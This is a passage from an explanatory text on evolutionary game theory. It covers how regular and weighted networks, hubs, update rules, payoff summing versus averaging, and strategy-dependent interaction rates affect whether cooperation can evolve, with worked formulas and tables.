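For N = 100 and k = 4, for example, the ratio is 98/23, or about 4.3. The simple rule is accurate when each player's neighbours are a small part of the population, but fails badly otherwise. Once every player has at least half of the population as neighbours, no benefit is large enough. In a well-mixed population of 100, where k = 99, the formula gives a ratio of −99. A negative ratio means that selection can favour spite, because harming everyone else improves a player's relative position. Here, a spiteful player gives up c to inflict a harm of more than 99c.

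In the same framework, a lone cooperator's fixation probability on a regular network is

1/N + (δ/2N) [b(N/k − 2) − c(N − 2)],

where δ is the strength of selection. With N = 100, k = 4, c = 1 and δ = 0.01, this is 1.09% for b = 5 and 0.86% for b = 3, against 1% for a neutral mutant.

The formula depends on the network only through N and k, so two regular networks with the same N and k have the same critical ratio, whatever their clustering coefficients. Triangles don't affect the ratio because a random walker takes three steps to return to its start around a triangle, and the calculation uses only the chance of returning within two. For example, a large square grid and a large kagome lattice, which both have four neighbours per node, both require b/c to exceed about 4. Only the kagome lattice protects cooperators when copying has very little noise, but low noise means strong selection, which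 the formula does not cover.

When players differ in their number of neighbours, one can find the meeting times by solving a system of linear equations, with one equation for each pair of players. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* reports results for every connected network of up to seven players. Selection can favour cooperation on 1 of the 6 networks with four players, 7 of the 21 with five, 43 of the 112 with six and 400 of the 853 with seven. Among 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players, 71% could favour cooperation, and the critical ratio was always above the average number of neighbours.

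### Why birth-death updating cancels the advantage

On regular networks, birth-death updating never favours cooperation, because a cooperator at the border with defectors competes directly with the neighbours it helps. As before, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator than the defector among its k − 1 other neighbours. But the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour, so on average both have the same number of cooperating neighbours and receive the same benefits. The cooperator's payoff is therefore lower by ck.

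The exact condition follows from comparing a cooperator with players one step away instead of two:

−ct₁ + b(t₂ − t₁) > 0.

Since t₁ = N − 1 and t₂ = N − 2, this becomes −(N − 1)c − b > 0, which is impossible when b and c are positive. Neither k nor any other feature of the network appears in the condition, so a ring does no better than a well-mixed population. A larger benefit slightly hurts cooperators. Allen and colleagues prove that this result holds on every network where all players have the same total link weight, even if some links are much stronger than others.

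Biologists knew about this cancellation before they studied games on networks. If offspring settle close to their parents, neighbours tend to be relatives, which should favour altruism. But these relatives also compete with each other for space. In 1992 Peter Taylor showed that the two effects can cancel exactly in a model of a subdivided population. That year David Sloan Wilson, Gregory Pollock and Lee Dugatkin reached a similar conclusion from simulations in which altruists had trouble spreading because they competed locally.

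Allen and colleagues show that the order of birth and death does not determine whether selection can favour cooperation. They consider two further rules, in which payoffs affect survival instead of reproduction. In the first, birth comes first: a random player reproduces and its offspring displaces a neighbour, most likely one with a low payoff. The condition in a large population is again b/c > k. In the second, players with low payoffs are more likely to die and a random neighbour fills the gap. Selection never favours cooperation under this rule, even though death comes first. Cooperators benefit from the network when selection acts among the neighbours of a single site, because those players are two steps apart, but not when it acts on the whole population at once.

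The same reasoning applies to help that travels further than one link, such as the useful chemicals that some microbes release and that spread to the cells around them. Under birth-death updating in a large population, selection favours producing such a chemical only if the producer's own benefit exceeds the cost. Under death-birth updating, selection favours producing it if the combined benefit to the producer and a randomly chosen neighbour exceeds the cost.

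Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, let each step follow death-birth updating with probability d and birth-death updating otherwise. They found that the outcome is qualitatively different only when d is exactly zero. Even a little competition between individuals two steps apart therefore makes cooperation possible, but the benefit may have to be large. On a large regular network, combining the two exact conditions in these proportions gives b/c > k/d. With four neighbours, the benefit must exceed 8 times the cost if half of the steps are death-birth, and 40 times the cost if a tenth are.

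### Strong and weak links

The rule b/c > k assumes that a player interacts equally often with each of its neighbours, but most animals and people interact more with some neighbours than with others. In a weighted network, the weight of a link determines both how often two players interact and how likely the offspring of one is to replace the other.

For death-birth updating on large networks, *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* gives a critical ratio of 1/p, if no single player accounts for much of the total link weight. Here p is the average chance that a neighbour picked by a player would pick that player back, with both picks made in proportion to link weight. If all links are equal, p is 1/k, which gives the earlier rule. If players form pairs with a strong link, p is close to 1, and so is the critical ratio.

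Suppose each player has one partner with link weight w and three other neighbours with link weight 1. The critical ratio in a large population is then (w + 3)²/(w² + 3).

| Partner's link weight w | Share of interactions with the partner | Critical ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 4.00 |
| 3 | 50% | 3.00 |
| 10 | 77% | 1.64 |
| 100 | 97% | 1.06 |

Strong pairs help cooperation because when one partner dies, the other usually fills its place, so the two are nearly always of the same type. A cooperator's help then goes mostly to another cooperator. In a pair of cooperators, each partner earns about b − c, while in a pair of defectors each earns about 0. The pairs compete with each other for neighbouring places, so any cooperation with a net benefit can succeed if the link between partners is strong enough.

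This works even if everyone is linked to everyone else. In a population of 100 where each player has a link of weight w to one partner and links of weight 1 to the other 98 players, selection can favour cooperation once w exceeds 12. At w = 100, when about half of a player's interactions are with its partner, the critical ratio is 4.1. If all links have equal weight, the same population has no positive critical ratio.

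Allen and colleagues turn this into a general measure for networks where all players have the same total link weight. A player's effective number of neighbours is one divided by the probability that two random picks, made in proportion to link weight, give the same neighbour. A player who spends half its time with one partner and spreads the rest thinly over hundreds of others has only about four effective neighbours. The network's effective degree is a weighted harmonic average of these numbers, and it replaces k in the formula for the critical ratio. Small values dominate a harmonic average, so a few players with many contacts raise the effective degree only slightly. One network of 30 players in their paper has 5.6 neighbours per player on average but an effective degree of only 2.47.

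Whether a real population's network can favour cooperation may depend on how its links are weighted. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* includes field data on associations among Grevy's zebras and among Asiatic wild asses. If every observed association counts equally, both networks are so dense that they behave like well-mixed populations. If associations that occur more often than expected by chance receive most of the weight, both networks can favour cooperation.

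### Protected sites under birth-death updating

Under birth-death updating, unequal link weights do not help cooperation succeed if all players have the same total link weight. Allen and colleagues left open whether cooperation could succeed when the totals differ. Chowdhury (2026), in *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks*, proved that it can. For any network of at least six sites with a path that visits every site once, and any b/c above 1, there are link weights for which weak selection favours cooperation. The links are equally strong in both directions, and players receive their average payoff over all interactions.

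The smallest example is a path of six sites, numbered 1 to 6, whose five links have weights Q, q, 1, q and Q, where q is large and Q is much larger. If q = 100 and Q = 10,000, a player at site 3 sends 99% of its offspring to site 2 and 1% to site 4. A player at site 2 sends 99% of its offspring to site 1 and only 1% to site 3. So site 3 has much more influence on site 2 than site 2 has on site 3, even though each link has the same weight in both directions. Without selection, offspring replace the player at site 3 only about a fiftieth as often as they replace the average player. The same is true of site 4.

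A cooperator's success among defectors depends on where it appears:

- If it appears at site 1, 2, 5 or 6, which happens two thirds of the time, the offspring of the nearest protected site soon replace it and any copies it has made.
- If it appears at site 3 or 4, it usually stays long enough for its offspring to take over the two sites on its side. The population then consists of three cooperators and three defectors.

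Each side now keeps its type until an offspring crosses the weak link in the middle. The cooperators mostly meet each other and earn about b − c, while the defectors earn about 0. A cooperator at the protected site is therefore more likely to send an offspring across than the defector opposite it, and that offspring usually converts the whole other side. With b = 2, c = 1 and δ = 0.1, the cooperators take over from this state 52.4% of the time in the limit of extreme weights. A lone cooperator's overall chance of taking over is a third of that, or 17.5%, compared with 16.7% for a neutral mutant.

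Direct neighbours still compete here, as they do on a regular network. But because each side is nearly always uniform, competition between two groups of three decides the outcome. Each group needs three sites because the player next to the protected site would keep overwriting it if it had nowhere else to send its offspring. On larger networks, one can choose suitable weights along the path and make all other links very weak.

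The weights have to be extreme if the benefit is only slightly larger than the cost. In the example, the strongest link is 10,000 times as strong as the weakest. Chowdhury shows that on a network of fixed size, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio approaches 1 only as the ratio of the strongest link to the weakest grows without limit. Very weak middle links also slow evolution. With q = 100, the contest between the two sides takes about 300 reproduction events on average, and this time grows in proportion to q.

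Smaller networks have higher limits. If a new cooperator is equally likely to appear anywhere, no choice of weights brings the critical ratio below 3/2 on a ring of five sites, 3 on a ring of four or 7 on a path of five. If new cooperators instead arise as mutant newborns, they rarely appear at protected sites, because those sites rarely receive offspring. Cooperation can then never gain an advantage on the path of five. It still can on networks of six or more sites that contain a suitable path, but the weights have to differ even more.

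Chowdhury's theorem shows what is possible, but not how often real populations come near it. To do so, a population would need some individuals who are hard to replace and whose offspring reliably replace those around them. Different groups of this kind would also need to have little contact with each other.

### Games played in groups

The impossibility under birth-death updating also depends on players meeting in pairs. *Public goods games on any population structure* (Wang and Su, 2026) extends the exact method to public goods games. Each player hosts a group made up of itself and all its neighbours, so it takes part in its own group and in each neighbour's group. In every group it belongs to, a cooperator contributes c, which adds rc to the shared pot. Players therefore also affect the payoffs of their neighbours' neighbours.

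Wang and Su calculated the critical value of r for all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight players, with all links weighted equally. Under each of three update rules (death-birth, birth-death and pairwise comparison), selection can favour cooperation on every network except the fully connected ones. In the donation game on the same networks, selection can favour cooperation on about 48% of them under death-birth updating and on none under the other two rules.

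Much of this difference comes from the payoffs rather than from who meets whom, because a cooperator in the group game gets back a share of its own contribution. The clearest case is the star network, where every other player is linked only to the hub. The star can never favour cooperation in the donation game, but in the group game it does in large populations if r > 4. An outer player belongs to two groups, its own, which has two members, and the hub's. If it cooperates, it contributes 2c in total and gets rc/2 back from its own group. All outer players get the same payoff from the hub's group, so that group doesn't affect the competition among them. A cooperating outer player therefore does better than a defecting one if rc/2 > 2c, or r > 4. But above that value an outer player also profits from its own contributions whatever anyone else does, so it no longer faces a dilemma.

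Structure helps cooperation more on some other networks. On a large square grid with eight neighbours, the critical r under death-birth updating is about 5.8. Every group has nine members, so at this r a cooperator gets back only about 64% of what it contributes and has to make up the rest by meeting other cooperators. The alliance network of 16 tribes in New Guinea is closer to the star. The average tribe has 7.25 allies, and Wang and Su's critical values lie between about 13 and 17, depending on the update rule and on whether payoffs are averaged or added up. At these values, a contributor in a group of average size gets back more than it put in.

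Triangles affect group games, although they do not affect the donation game on regular networks. Wang and Su started with rings of 100 players, each with four neighbours, and moved links at random, which destroys triangles. The critical r rose as triangles disappeared, but the effect was substantial only under death-birth updating. Under that rule, the benefits of cooperation and the competition for places both reach players two steps away, and triangles affect how much the benefits and the competition overlap.

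### When selection is not weak

The critical ratios above remain useful somewhat beyond the limit of weak selection. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* reports that they were still accurate in simulations on four random networks of 100 players where cooperating lowers fitness by 2.5%, a reduction measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast.

There is no comparable formula for stronger selection. Allen and colleagues note that deciding which type selection favours on an arbitrary network is then PSPACE-complete, or as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. *Promoters of cooperation in evolutionary games* (Svoboda and Chatterjee, 2025) nevertheless shows how to construct, for every strength of selection and every b/c above 1, a network that provably favours cooperation. Previously, researchers knew of such networks only for b/c above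 1.5 under weak selection, and the range between 1 and 2 was open for medium and strong selection. Strong pairs had already brought the ratio close to 1 under weak selection, so the open question for weak selection presumably concerned networks with equal link weights. Each of Svoboda and Chatterjee's networks favours cooperation over a range of benefits and selection strengths.

Strong selection can also raise the chance that cooperation succeeds far above the 1.09% in the earlier example. Svoboda and Chatterjee (2024) present networks on which cooperation spreads quickly and with high probability, even if few players cooperate at first and the temptation to defect is high.

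On the lattice, strong selection can even reverse a result that holds under weak selection. The noisy copying rule that Hauert and Szabó used is a form of pairwise comparison, in which direct neighbours compete. Under weak selection, this rule never favours cooperation on a regular network, for the same reason that birth-death updating doesn't. Yet in Hauert and Szabó's simulations with little noise, cooperators survived if the benefit was large enough. Weak selection corresponds to very noisy copying, which also eliminates cooperators on the same lattice in the mild game.

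## Networks with hubs: players with unequal numbers of interactions

In most real networks a few individuals, known as hubs, have far more contacts than the rest. In 2005 two physicists, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco, reported that cooperators do far better on networks with hubs than on lattices. Their result depends on the assumption that a player with more neighbours plays more often and keeps everything it earns. This assumption makes no difference on a regular network, where everyone has the same number of neighbours.

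### Santos and Pacheco's simulations

In *Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation* (2005), Santos and Pacheco used networks that grow one player at a time. Each newcomer links to existing players with probability proportional to the number of neighbours those players already have, so early players keep gaining links. This produces a scale-free network, in which the share of players with k neighbours falls roughly as 1/k³. When players average four neighbours, half have only two, but about one in 270 has 40 or more.

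The game was Nowak and May's, without self-interaction, and b is again the payoff a defector gets from a cooperator. Half of the 10,000 players started as cooperators. In each generation everyone played once with every neighbour and added up the payoffs. Each player x then picked a random neighbour y and, if y had earned more, copied it with probability

(P_y − P_x) / (b × k_max),

where P is a player's total payoff and k_max is the larger of the two players' degrees.

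Cooperators dominated for every b between 1 and 2. *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (Szolnoki, Perc and Danku, 2007) found the same with 10,000 players and an average of four neighbours. On comparable regular networks, cooperators practically die out once b exceeds about 1.2. In an early reply, *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, Wu, Xu and Wang objected that the outcome depends strongly on the copying rule.

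### Why cooperating hubs last and defecting hubs do not

A cooperating hub with 40 neighbours, half of whom cooperate, earns 20. If b = 1.5, a defector with two neighbours earns at most 3, so when it compares itself with the hub, it copies the hub with a probability of at least 28%. Each neighbour that switches to cooperation adds 1 to the hub's payoff, up to a maximum of 40.

A defecting hub in the same position starts with a higher payoff, 30. Its neighbours copy it too, but each one that does lowers the hub's payoff by 1.5. Once all of them defect, the hub earns nothing, and any neighbour with a cooperating contact elsewhere can earn more.

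Hubs also compete with each other. Suppose a cooperating hub surrounded by cooperators is linked to a defecting hub surrounded by defectors, and each has 40 neighbours. The cooperating hub earns 39 and the defecting hub 1.5, so the defecting hub has a 62% chance of switching when it compares itself with the cooperating hub. But it picks that neighbour only once in 40 comparisons, so the change can take a long time. In one run by Szolnoki and colleagues, the last defecting hub kept defecting for about 16,000 generations. When it switched, the defectors around it soon followed, and the share of cooperators jumped.

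Cooperation depends on links between hubs as well as on the number of neighbours. *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) compared grown networks, where the oldest hubs tend to be neighbours, with random networks that had the same degree distribution. Cooperators did well on both, but better where hubs were neighbours. This held for populations of 100 to 100,000 players.

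Santos and colleagues also varied S, the payoff from cooperating with a defector. The 2005 result came from a game with S at 0, the mildest version of the dilemma. Scale-free networks largely neutralised the temptation to defect, but a negative S remained a serious threat to cooperation because a hub has many neighbours who can exploit it. If S is −0.5 and only ten of a cooperating hub's 40 neighbours cooperate, the hub earns 10 − 15 = −5, and nobody has a reason to copy it. With S at 0 it would earn 10.

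### How degree sets the interaction rate

Playing once with every neighbour means that a player with 40 neighbours plays 20 times as often as a player with two. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, derived the rates for a different assumption, under which every player starts the same number m of interactions, each with a random neighbour. A player also takes part in interactions that its neighbours start, and a neighbour with d_j neighbours picks it with probability 1/d_j. If the degrees of neighbours are uncorrelated, players i and j are linked with probability d_i d_j/(d̄N), where d̄ is the average degree and N the number of players. Multiplying the two probabilities cancels d_j, and adding up over the other N − 1 players gives

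n_i = m[1 + ((N − 1)/N)(d_i/d̄)].

In a large network with an average degree of 4, a player with 40 neighbours has about 11m interactions and a player with two has about 1.5m. The hub is still about 7 times as active, instead of 20 times. A player's interaction rate depends only on its place in the network, not on whether it cooperates.

The formula is less accurate when hubs mostly have neighbours with few links. The extreme case is a star, here with 100 outer players linked only to the hub. If everyone starts one interaction, every outer player has to pick the hub. The hub therefore has 101 interactions, but the formula gives about 51.

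### What happens with averaged payoffs

One can remove the hubs' advantage by dividing each player's total payoff by its number of neighbours. On a regular network this only weakens selection, because it divides everyone's payoff by the same number. On a scale-free network it changes the outcome. Szolnoki and colleagues moved gradually from one method to the other by giving each player the payoff

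αP + (1 − α)P/k,

so that α = 1 means summing and α = 0 means averaging. Cooperation declined steadily as α fell. With full averaging, cooperators practically died out for b above 1.2, much as they do on regular networks.

Hubs nonetheless mostly kept cooperating until α was almost zero. At b = 1.5, a hub with 40 cooperating neighbours gets 1 + 39α, while a defector with two cooperating neighbours gets 1.5 + 1.5α, so the hub gets more when α is above about 0.013. But at small α the difference is small, and the hub often falls behind when some of its neighbours defect. In the simulations, hubs with such small leads changed strategy too often to keep cooperators around them. Strategies generally spread from players with many neighbours to players with few, reversing direction only with full averaging.

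The star network shows the difference between summing and averaging payoffs. Maciejewski and colleagues studied the donation game on it under weak selection, with a form of pairwise comparison in which the hub and a leaf compare payoffs. In a large population, selection favours cooperation if b/c > 3 when payoffs are summed, but never when they are averaged.

The number 3 follows from the meeting times used for fixed networks. With summed payoffs, the hub's total dwarfs any leaf's, so only the hub's payoff matters in a comparison. Selection favours cooperation if the hub earns more while it cooperates itself than while a random leaf cooperates:

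−cT + b(T − t₁) > −c(T − t₁) + b(T − t₂).

Here t₁ is the meeting time of the hub's lineage and a leaf's, and t₂ is that of two leaves' lineages. The condition simplifies to b/c > t₁/(t₂ − t₁). Each lineage moves once per unit of time on average, so the first move by either of two lineages takes half a unit on average. If both lineages are at leaves, that move takes one of them to the hub, so t₂ = 1/2 + t₁. If one is at the hub and the other at a leaf, the move either brings them together or takes the hub's lineage to another leaf, with equal probability, so t₁ = 1/2 + t₂/2. These equations give t₁ = 3/2 and t₂ = 2, so the condition is b/c > 3.

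Averaging payoffs removes this possibility because it changes the game that each player faces. On a star with N leaves, a cooperating leaf bears the full cost c but raises the hub's average payoff by only b/N, while a cooperating hub gives each leaf the full b at a cost of only c/N per leaf. Since nearly all players are leaves, cooperation costs most players far more than the benefit it provides.

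### Costs per link and shifted payoffs

Summing payoffs favours hubs only if interactions bring a net gain. Masuda, in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* (2007), subtracted a cost h per link from every player's payoff, whatever the player's strategy. He used networks of 5,000 players with an average of eight neighbours, and the same payoffs and copying rule as Santos and Pacheco.

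On random regular networks h made no difference, because everyone paid the same total. On scale-free networks the outcome depended on its size:

- With h below 0.24, cooperators did better than on regular networks, as in the earlier simulations.
- At h = 0.3, scale-free networks had more cooperators only if the temptation to defect was at most 1.4. At h = 0.6 this limit fell to 1.1, and at h = 1 the advantage was gone.
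- With h above about 2, the share of cooperators stayed near its starting value of 50%.

Cooperation survives in the last result only because strategies change very slowly. Players with few neighbours lose least, so they have little reason to copy anyone, and some kept their initial strategy for more than 300,000 generations. Masuda expects the share of cooperators to fall eventually.

A cost of 0.24 is only about a quarter of what a cooperator earns from another cooperator, but it matters because hubs incur it so often. A cooperating hub with 40 neighbours, half of whom cooperate, earns 20 − 40h. A cooperator with two neighbours, one of whom cooperates, earns 1 − 2h. At h = 0.2 the hub earns 12 and the other cooperator 0.6, but at h = 0.6 the hub earns −4 and the other −0.2. Players then copy those with few neighbours instead of the hubs.

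Including h subtracts the same constant from all four payoffs. In a well-mixed population or on a regular network, this has no effect because selection depends only on differences between payoffs, so theorists often set the payoff for mutual defection to zero without comment. On a network with hubs, that choice matters. Adding 1 to every payoff means that a defecting hub with 40 defecting neighbours earns 40 rather than 0. Its neighbours with few links can't match that, so only another hub can displace it.

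Cooperation also depends on how a cooperator's costs grow with its number of neighbours. In *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* (2009), Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos compared cooperators who pay the full cost in every game with cooperators who divide one fixed cost among all their neighbours. On scale-free networks, cooperators could dominate in the first case, but their advantage was much larger in the second, where a cooperator at a hub pays no more in total than any other cooperator.

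### When interactions become more frequent

In most of these simulations, players finish all their games before anyone copies, but Maciejewski and colleagues let games and copying overlap. At each step, a random player either starts an interaction, with probability ω, or compares its payoff with a neighbour's and may copy that neighbour's strategy. A player's payoffs add up until it copies someone, then reset to zero. On average, a player starts ω/(1 − ω) interactions between comparisons, which is one third at ω = 0.25 and nine at ω = 0.9.

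Scale-free networks supported more cooperation than lattices when interactions were rare compared with copying. Cooperation peaked at an ω of about 0.25 on scale-free networks and about 0.5 on lattices, and the difference between the networks almost vanished as ω approached 1. On a lattice, some players interact more by chance, earn more, and so rarely copy anyone. They keep accumulating payoffs and end up in the same position as hubs. Because players in this position rarely change strategy, the starting arrangement has a lasting effect on both kinds of network.

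This suggests that unequal activity might help cooperators even without hubs. Miyagawa and Ichinose (2024) tested this in *Effects of non-uniform number of actions by Hawkes process on spatial cooperation*, using a 100×100 lattice where a cooperator helped all its neighbours each time it acted. When everyone acted exactly once per generation, cooperators disappeared once the benefit fell below about 4.3 times the cost. When the number of actions was random with an average of one, more than half of the players still cooperated at a benefit-to-cost ratio of about 2.1. Cooperators survived at even lower ratios if acting once made a player more likely to act again.

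However, some of this may have little to do with activity itself. When the number of actions is random, about 37% of cooperators do nothing in a given generation. They give up no payoff, so they earn as much as a defector in their place would, and they can still pass on cooperation to neighbours who copy them.

### When to sum and when to average

The table shows how much the accounting method matters by comparing a cooperating hub, whose 40 neighbours all cooperate, with a defector whose two neighbours both cooperate. The average degree is 4 and b = 1.5.

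| Accounting | Cooperating hub | Defector with two neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, one game per neighbour | 40 | 3 |
| Sum, each player starts one game | 11 | 2.25 |
| Sum, with a cost of 1 per link | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1.5 |

Summing payoffs is the better description if each additional contact improves a player's chances of surviving or reproducing. An animal that receives food from ten partners can raise more young than one that receives food from two, if each partner gives the same amount. Summing also keeps the game the same for everyone, so Maciejewski and colleagues prefer it for comparing networks. They add that interactions take time, so a hub may not manage to play with all its neighbours before it or they change strategy.

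Averaging describes payoffs better if contacts compete for a fixed amount of time or capacity. A microbe that takes up a useful chemical from its surroundings may benefit according to the share of producers around it, not their number. Chowdhury uses averaged payoffs for such cases, with contact weights that add up to a fixed total. Averaging also makes sense for people who judge a strategy by its return per encounter, though we can only find out by experiment whether people copy each other this way at all.

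Many real cases lie in between, because additional contacts bring more benefits but also take effort to maintain. Hubs then help cooperation only if contacts, including those with defectors, are typically worth more than the effort of maintaining them. Even then, more inequality is not necessarily better. Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017) found in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes* that cooperation does best when degrees differ moderately.

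### A single cooperator, and links that switch on and off

Santos and Pacheco started with half of the players cooperating, including about half of the hubs. A single cooperator, by contrast, usually starts at a site with few neighbours, in a network where every hub defects. Hubs reduce its chance of taking over. Under weak selection, scale-free networks have a higher critical benefit-to-cost ratio than regular networks with the same average degree, even with summed payoffs. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013) found in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* that a cooperator is more likely to take over if it starts at a site with more neighbours.

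Both results assume that links are permanent. In *Temporality modulates the effect of network heterogeneity on cooperation fixation*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2026) let links switch on and off. They started with a network of 200 players with six neighbours on average and activated a random fraction p of its links. One player could copy a neighbour in each round, and after g rounds they drew a new set of links. They summed payoffs and estimated each fixation probability from 400,000 runs.

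When 30% of links were active, so that a player had 1.8 active neighbours on average, scale-free networks had a lower critical ratio than regular ones at every value of g shown. With 70% active, regular networks had the lower ratio, as they do when links are permanent.

Li and colleagues attribute this to how long a takeover takes. On a network with hubs, a strategy spreads quickly because one hub can pass it to many players. On a regular network, cooperators are somewhat more likely to take over eventually, but they may not have spread far before the links change. The gain in speed from hubs is large and the loss in eventual success small when few links are active, and the reverse is true when many are. The advantage of hubs also shrinks as g grows, because a takeover then has time to finish on either kind of network. Cooperation did worst when scale-free and regular networks alternated,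 probably because each change broke up groups of cooperators.

The same pattern appeared in records of face-to-face contact at a conference, a hospital, a high school and an office. Li and colleagues divided each record into time windows and compared it with artificial networks that had the same number of links in each window, spread evenly among people. With windows of 30 minutes at the conference and hospital and two hours at the school and office, cooperation was more likely to take over on the real networks. With windows of 6 to 12 hours, which contain many more links, it was more likely to take over on the artificial ones. Which network favors cooperation more therefore depends partly on the window length, which determines how long a contact is counted as lasting.

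Masuda's objection has less force here because, under weak selection, a cost that cooperators and defectors both incur for each link cancels out of the fixation probability, as long as the first cooperator is equally likely to appear at any node. The cost matters in the earlier simulations because payoffs there strongly affect who copies whom.

Like switching links, letting players reconsider their strategies at different rates can reverse the ranking. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* (2024) reports that scale-free networks can then help a single cooperator take over.

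### Weaker links between hubs

Hubs can help cooperation even with averaged payoffs and permanent links, if the links differ in strength. In *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the link between players i and j a weight proportional to 1/(d_i d_j), where d_i is the number of neighbours of player i. A link between two players with two neighbours each is then 400 times as strong as a link between two hubs with 40 each. They studied the donation game and the public goods game under death-birth updating and weak selection.

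These weights lowered the critical values in both games, and networks with unequal degrees could then do better than regular ones. Wang and colleagues tested the weights on 30,000 random networks and on 13 real ones, including email, Facebook and collaboration networks.

The weights help partly by creating strong pairs. If a player with two neighbours is linked to another such player and to a hub with 40 neighbours, about 95% of its interactions are with the other two-neighbour player. The weights also remove most of the hubs' extra activity. A player's total link weight is the average of 1/d_j over its neighbours, which does not depend on its own degree if neighbours' degrees are uncorrelated. Hubs therefore still have many neighbours but interact about as often as everyone else. This is nearly the opposite of why cooperators benefit in Santos and Pacheco's simulations, where hubs led because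 they played so much more.

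## Interaction rates that depend on strategy

On a network with hubs, how often a player interacts depends on its position, not on whether it cooperates. Taylor and Nowak (2006), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Non-Uniform Interaction Rates*, studied a population without network positions, in which how often two players interact depends only on their strategies. The payoffs from each interaction stay the same, so any advantage for cooperators has to come from whom they interact with.

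### A population without a network

Taylor and Nowak treat meetings like chemical reactions. Two cooperators interact at rate r₁, a cooperator and a defector at rate r₂, and two defectors at rate r₃. If a share x of the population cooperates and y = 1 − x defects, a cooperator meets other cooperators in proportion to r₁x and defectors in proportion to r₂y. Fitness is the average payoff per meeting:

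f(C) = (R r₁x + S r₂y) / (r₁x + r₂y)

f(D) = (T r₂x + P r₃y) / (r₂x + r₃y)

Because payoffs are averages, a player gains nothing just by interacting more often, whereas a hub benefits from its extra interactions when payoffs are summed. Only the ratios between the rates matter, so one can set r₂ to 1.

If all three rates are equal, both denominators are constant and each fitness is a straight line in x. If the rates differ, the denominators also change with x, and the lines become curves. The table shows this for r₁ = r₃ = 4, so any given pair of cooperators meets four times as often as a mixed pair. The payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton used in 1981.

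| Share of cooperators | Cooperators among a cooperator's partners | Cooperators among a defector's partners | f(C) | f(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.3% | 0.12 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 31% | 2.7% | 0.92 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 2.40 | 1.80 |
| 90% | 97% | 69% | 2.92 | 3.77 |

Cooperators earn more than defectors at 50%, but less at 10% and 90%. Their payoff curves therefore cross twice, so they cannot both be straight lines.

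### The condition for coexistence

To find the crossings, set the two fitnesses equal and write z for x/y, the number of cooperators per defector. This gives a quadratic equation:

r₁(T − R)z² − [r₁r₃(R − P) − (T − S)]z + r₃(P − S) = 0.

It has two positive solutions if r₁r₃ > ρ², where

ρ = [√((T − R)(P − S)) + √((R − S)(T − P))] / (R − P).

For the payoffs in the table, ρ is about 2.44, so r₁r₃ must exceed 5.95. Below that, defectors take over from any starting mix. With r₁ = r₃ = 4 the equation becomes 8z² − 27z + 4 = 0, and its solutions correspond to 13% and 76% cooperators. Since cooperators earn more at 50%, which lies between the two, their share moves away from 13% and towards 76%. Cooperators who start below 13% die out, and those who start above it settle at 76%. (The manuscript's main text labels the smaller solution as the stable one, but its appendix agrees with this check.)

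In the donation game, the condition follows from the assortment condition, b(p − q) > c. Assortment is close to zero when either type is rare, and in between it reaches a maximum of

(√(r₁r₃) − 1) / (√(r₁r₃) + 1).

Cooperators can earn more than defectors at some mix of the two only if this maximum exceeds c/b. Rearranging gives r₁r₃ > ((b + c)/(b − c))². In *On stability in dynamical Prisoner's dilemma game with non-uniform interaction rates*, Shehata (2011) derived the same condition from the quadratic. For b = 3 and c = 1, r₁r₃ must exceed 4.

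Taylor and Nowak also conclude that if r₁ = r₃, the two balances first appear at 41% cooperators in every prisoner's dilemma. This contradicts their general formula, which gives √(P − S) / (√(T − R) + √(P − S)). That is 41% for the payoffs in the table but 50% in the donation game, as Shehata found.

Only the product r₁r₃ determines whether coexistence is possible, but the two rates affect the positions of the balances differently. In each row below, the product is 16 and the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0.

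| r₁ | r₃ | Cooperators must start above | They settle at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 4% | 45% |
| 4 | 4 | 13% | 76% |
| 1 | 16 | 38% | 93% |

A high r₁ helps cooperators when they are few, because it lets them find each other. A high r₃ matters most when defectors are few, because they then interact mostly with each other instead of exploiting cooperators. In the table, the share of cooperators is largest when defectors mostly meet defectors and cooperators have no tendency to meet their own type.

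Taylor and Nowak analyzed all games between two strategies and found that unequal rates can create new balances only where one strategy is the better reply to both, as defection is here. In the snowdrift game, where the two types coexist even at equal rates, raising r₁ or r₃ only increases the share of cooperators.

### Why a few cooperators are not enough

A lone cooperator has no other cooperator to meet, however high r₁ is. It earns S from every meeting, which is less than the P that the defectors around it earn. Taylor and Nowak show more generally that when everyone plays a strategy that is strictly the best reply to itself, a few players of another type cannot increase at any positive interaction rates. Unequal rates can therefore maintain cooperation but cannot start it from a few cooperators.

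Higher rates lower the starting share that cooperators need. With r₁ = r₃ = 100, the share is 0.5%, or five players in a population of 1,000. A few cooperators might reach that number by chance. With r₁ = r₃ = 4, a population of 100 would need 14 cooperators, a number they are much less likely to reach against selection.

A lone defector among cooperators faces no such barrier, because it meets only cooperators and earns T, which is more than R. Cooperators therefore never take over completely at any finite interaction rates.

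The barrier for cooperators exists only if P is strictly greater than S. In Nowak and May's lattice game the two are equal. Taylor and Nowak's condition for such ties implies that a few cooperators can increase if r₁r₃ exceeds (T − P)/(R − P), which equals b in Nowak and May's notation. At b = 1.5, rates of r₁ = r₃ = 1.25 would be enough.

### A fixed chance of meeting one's own type

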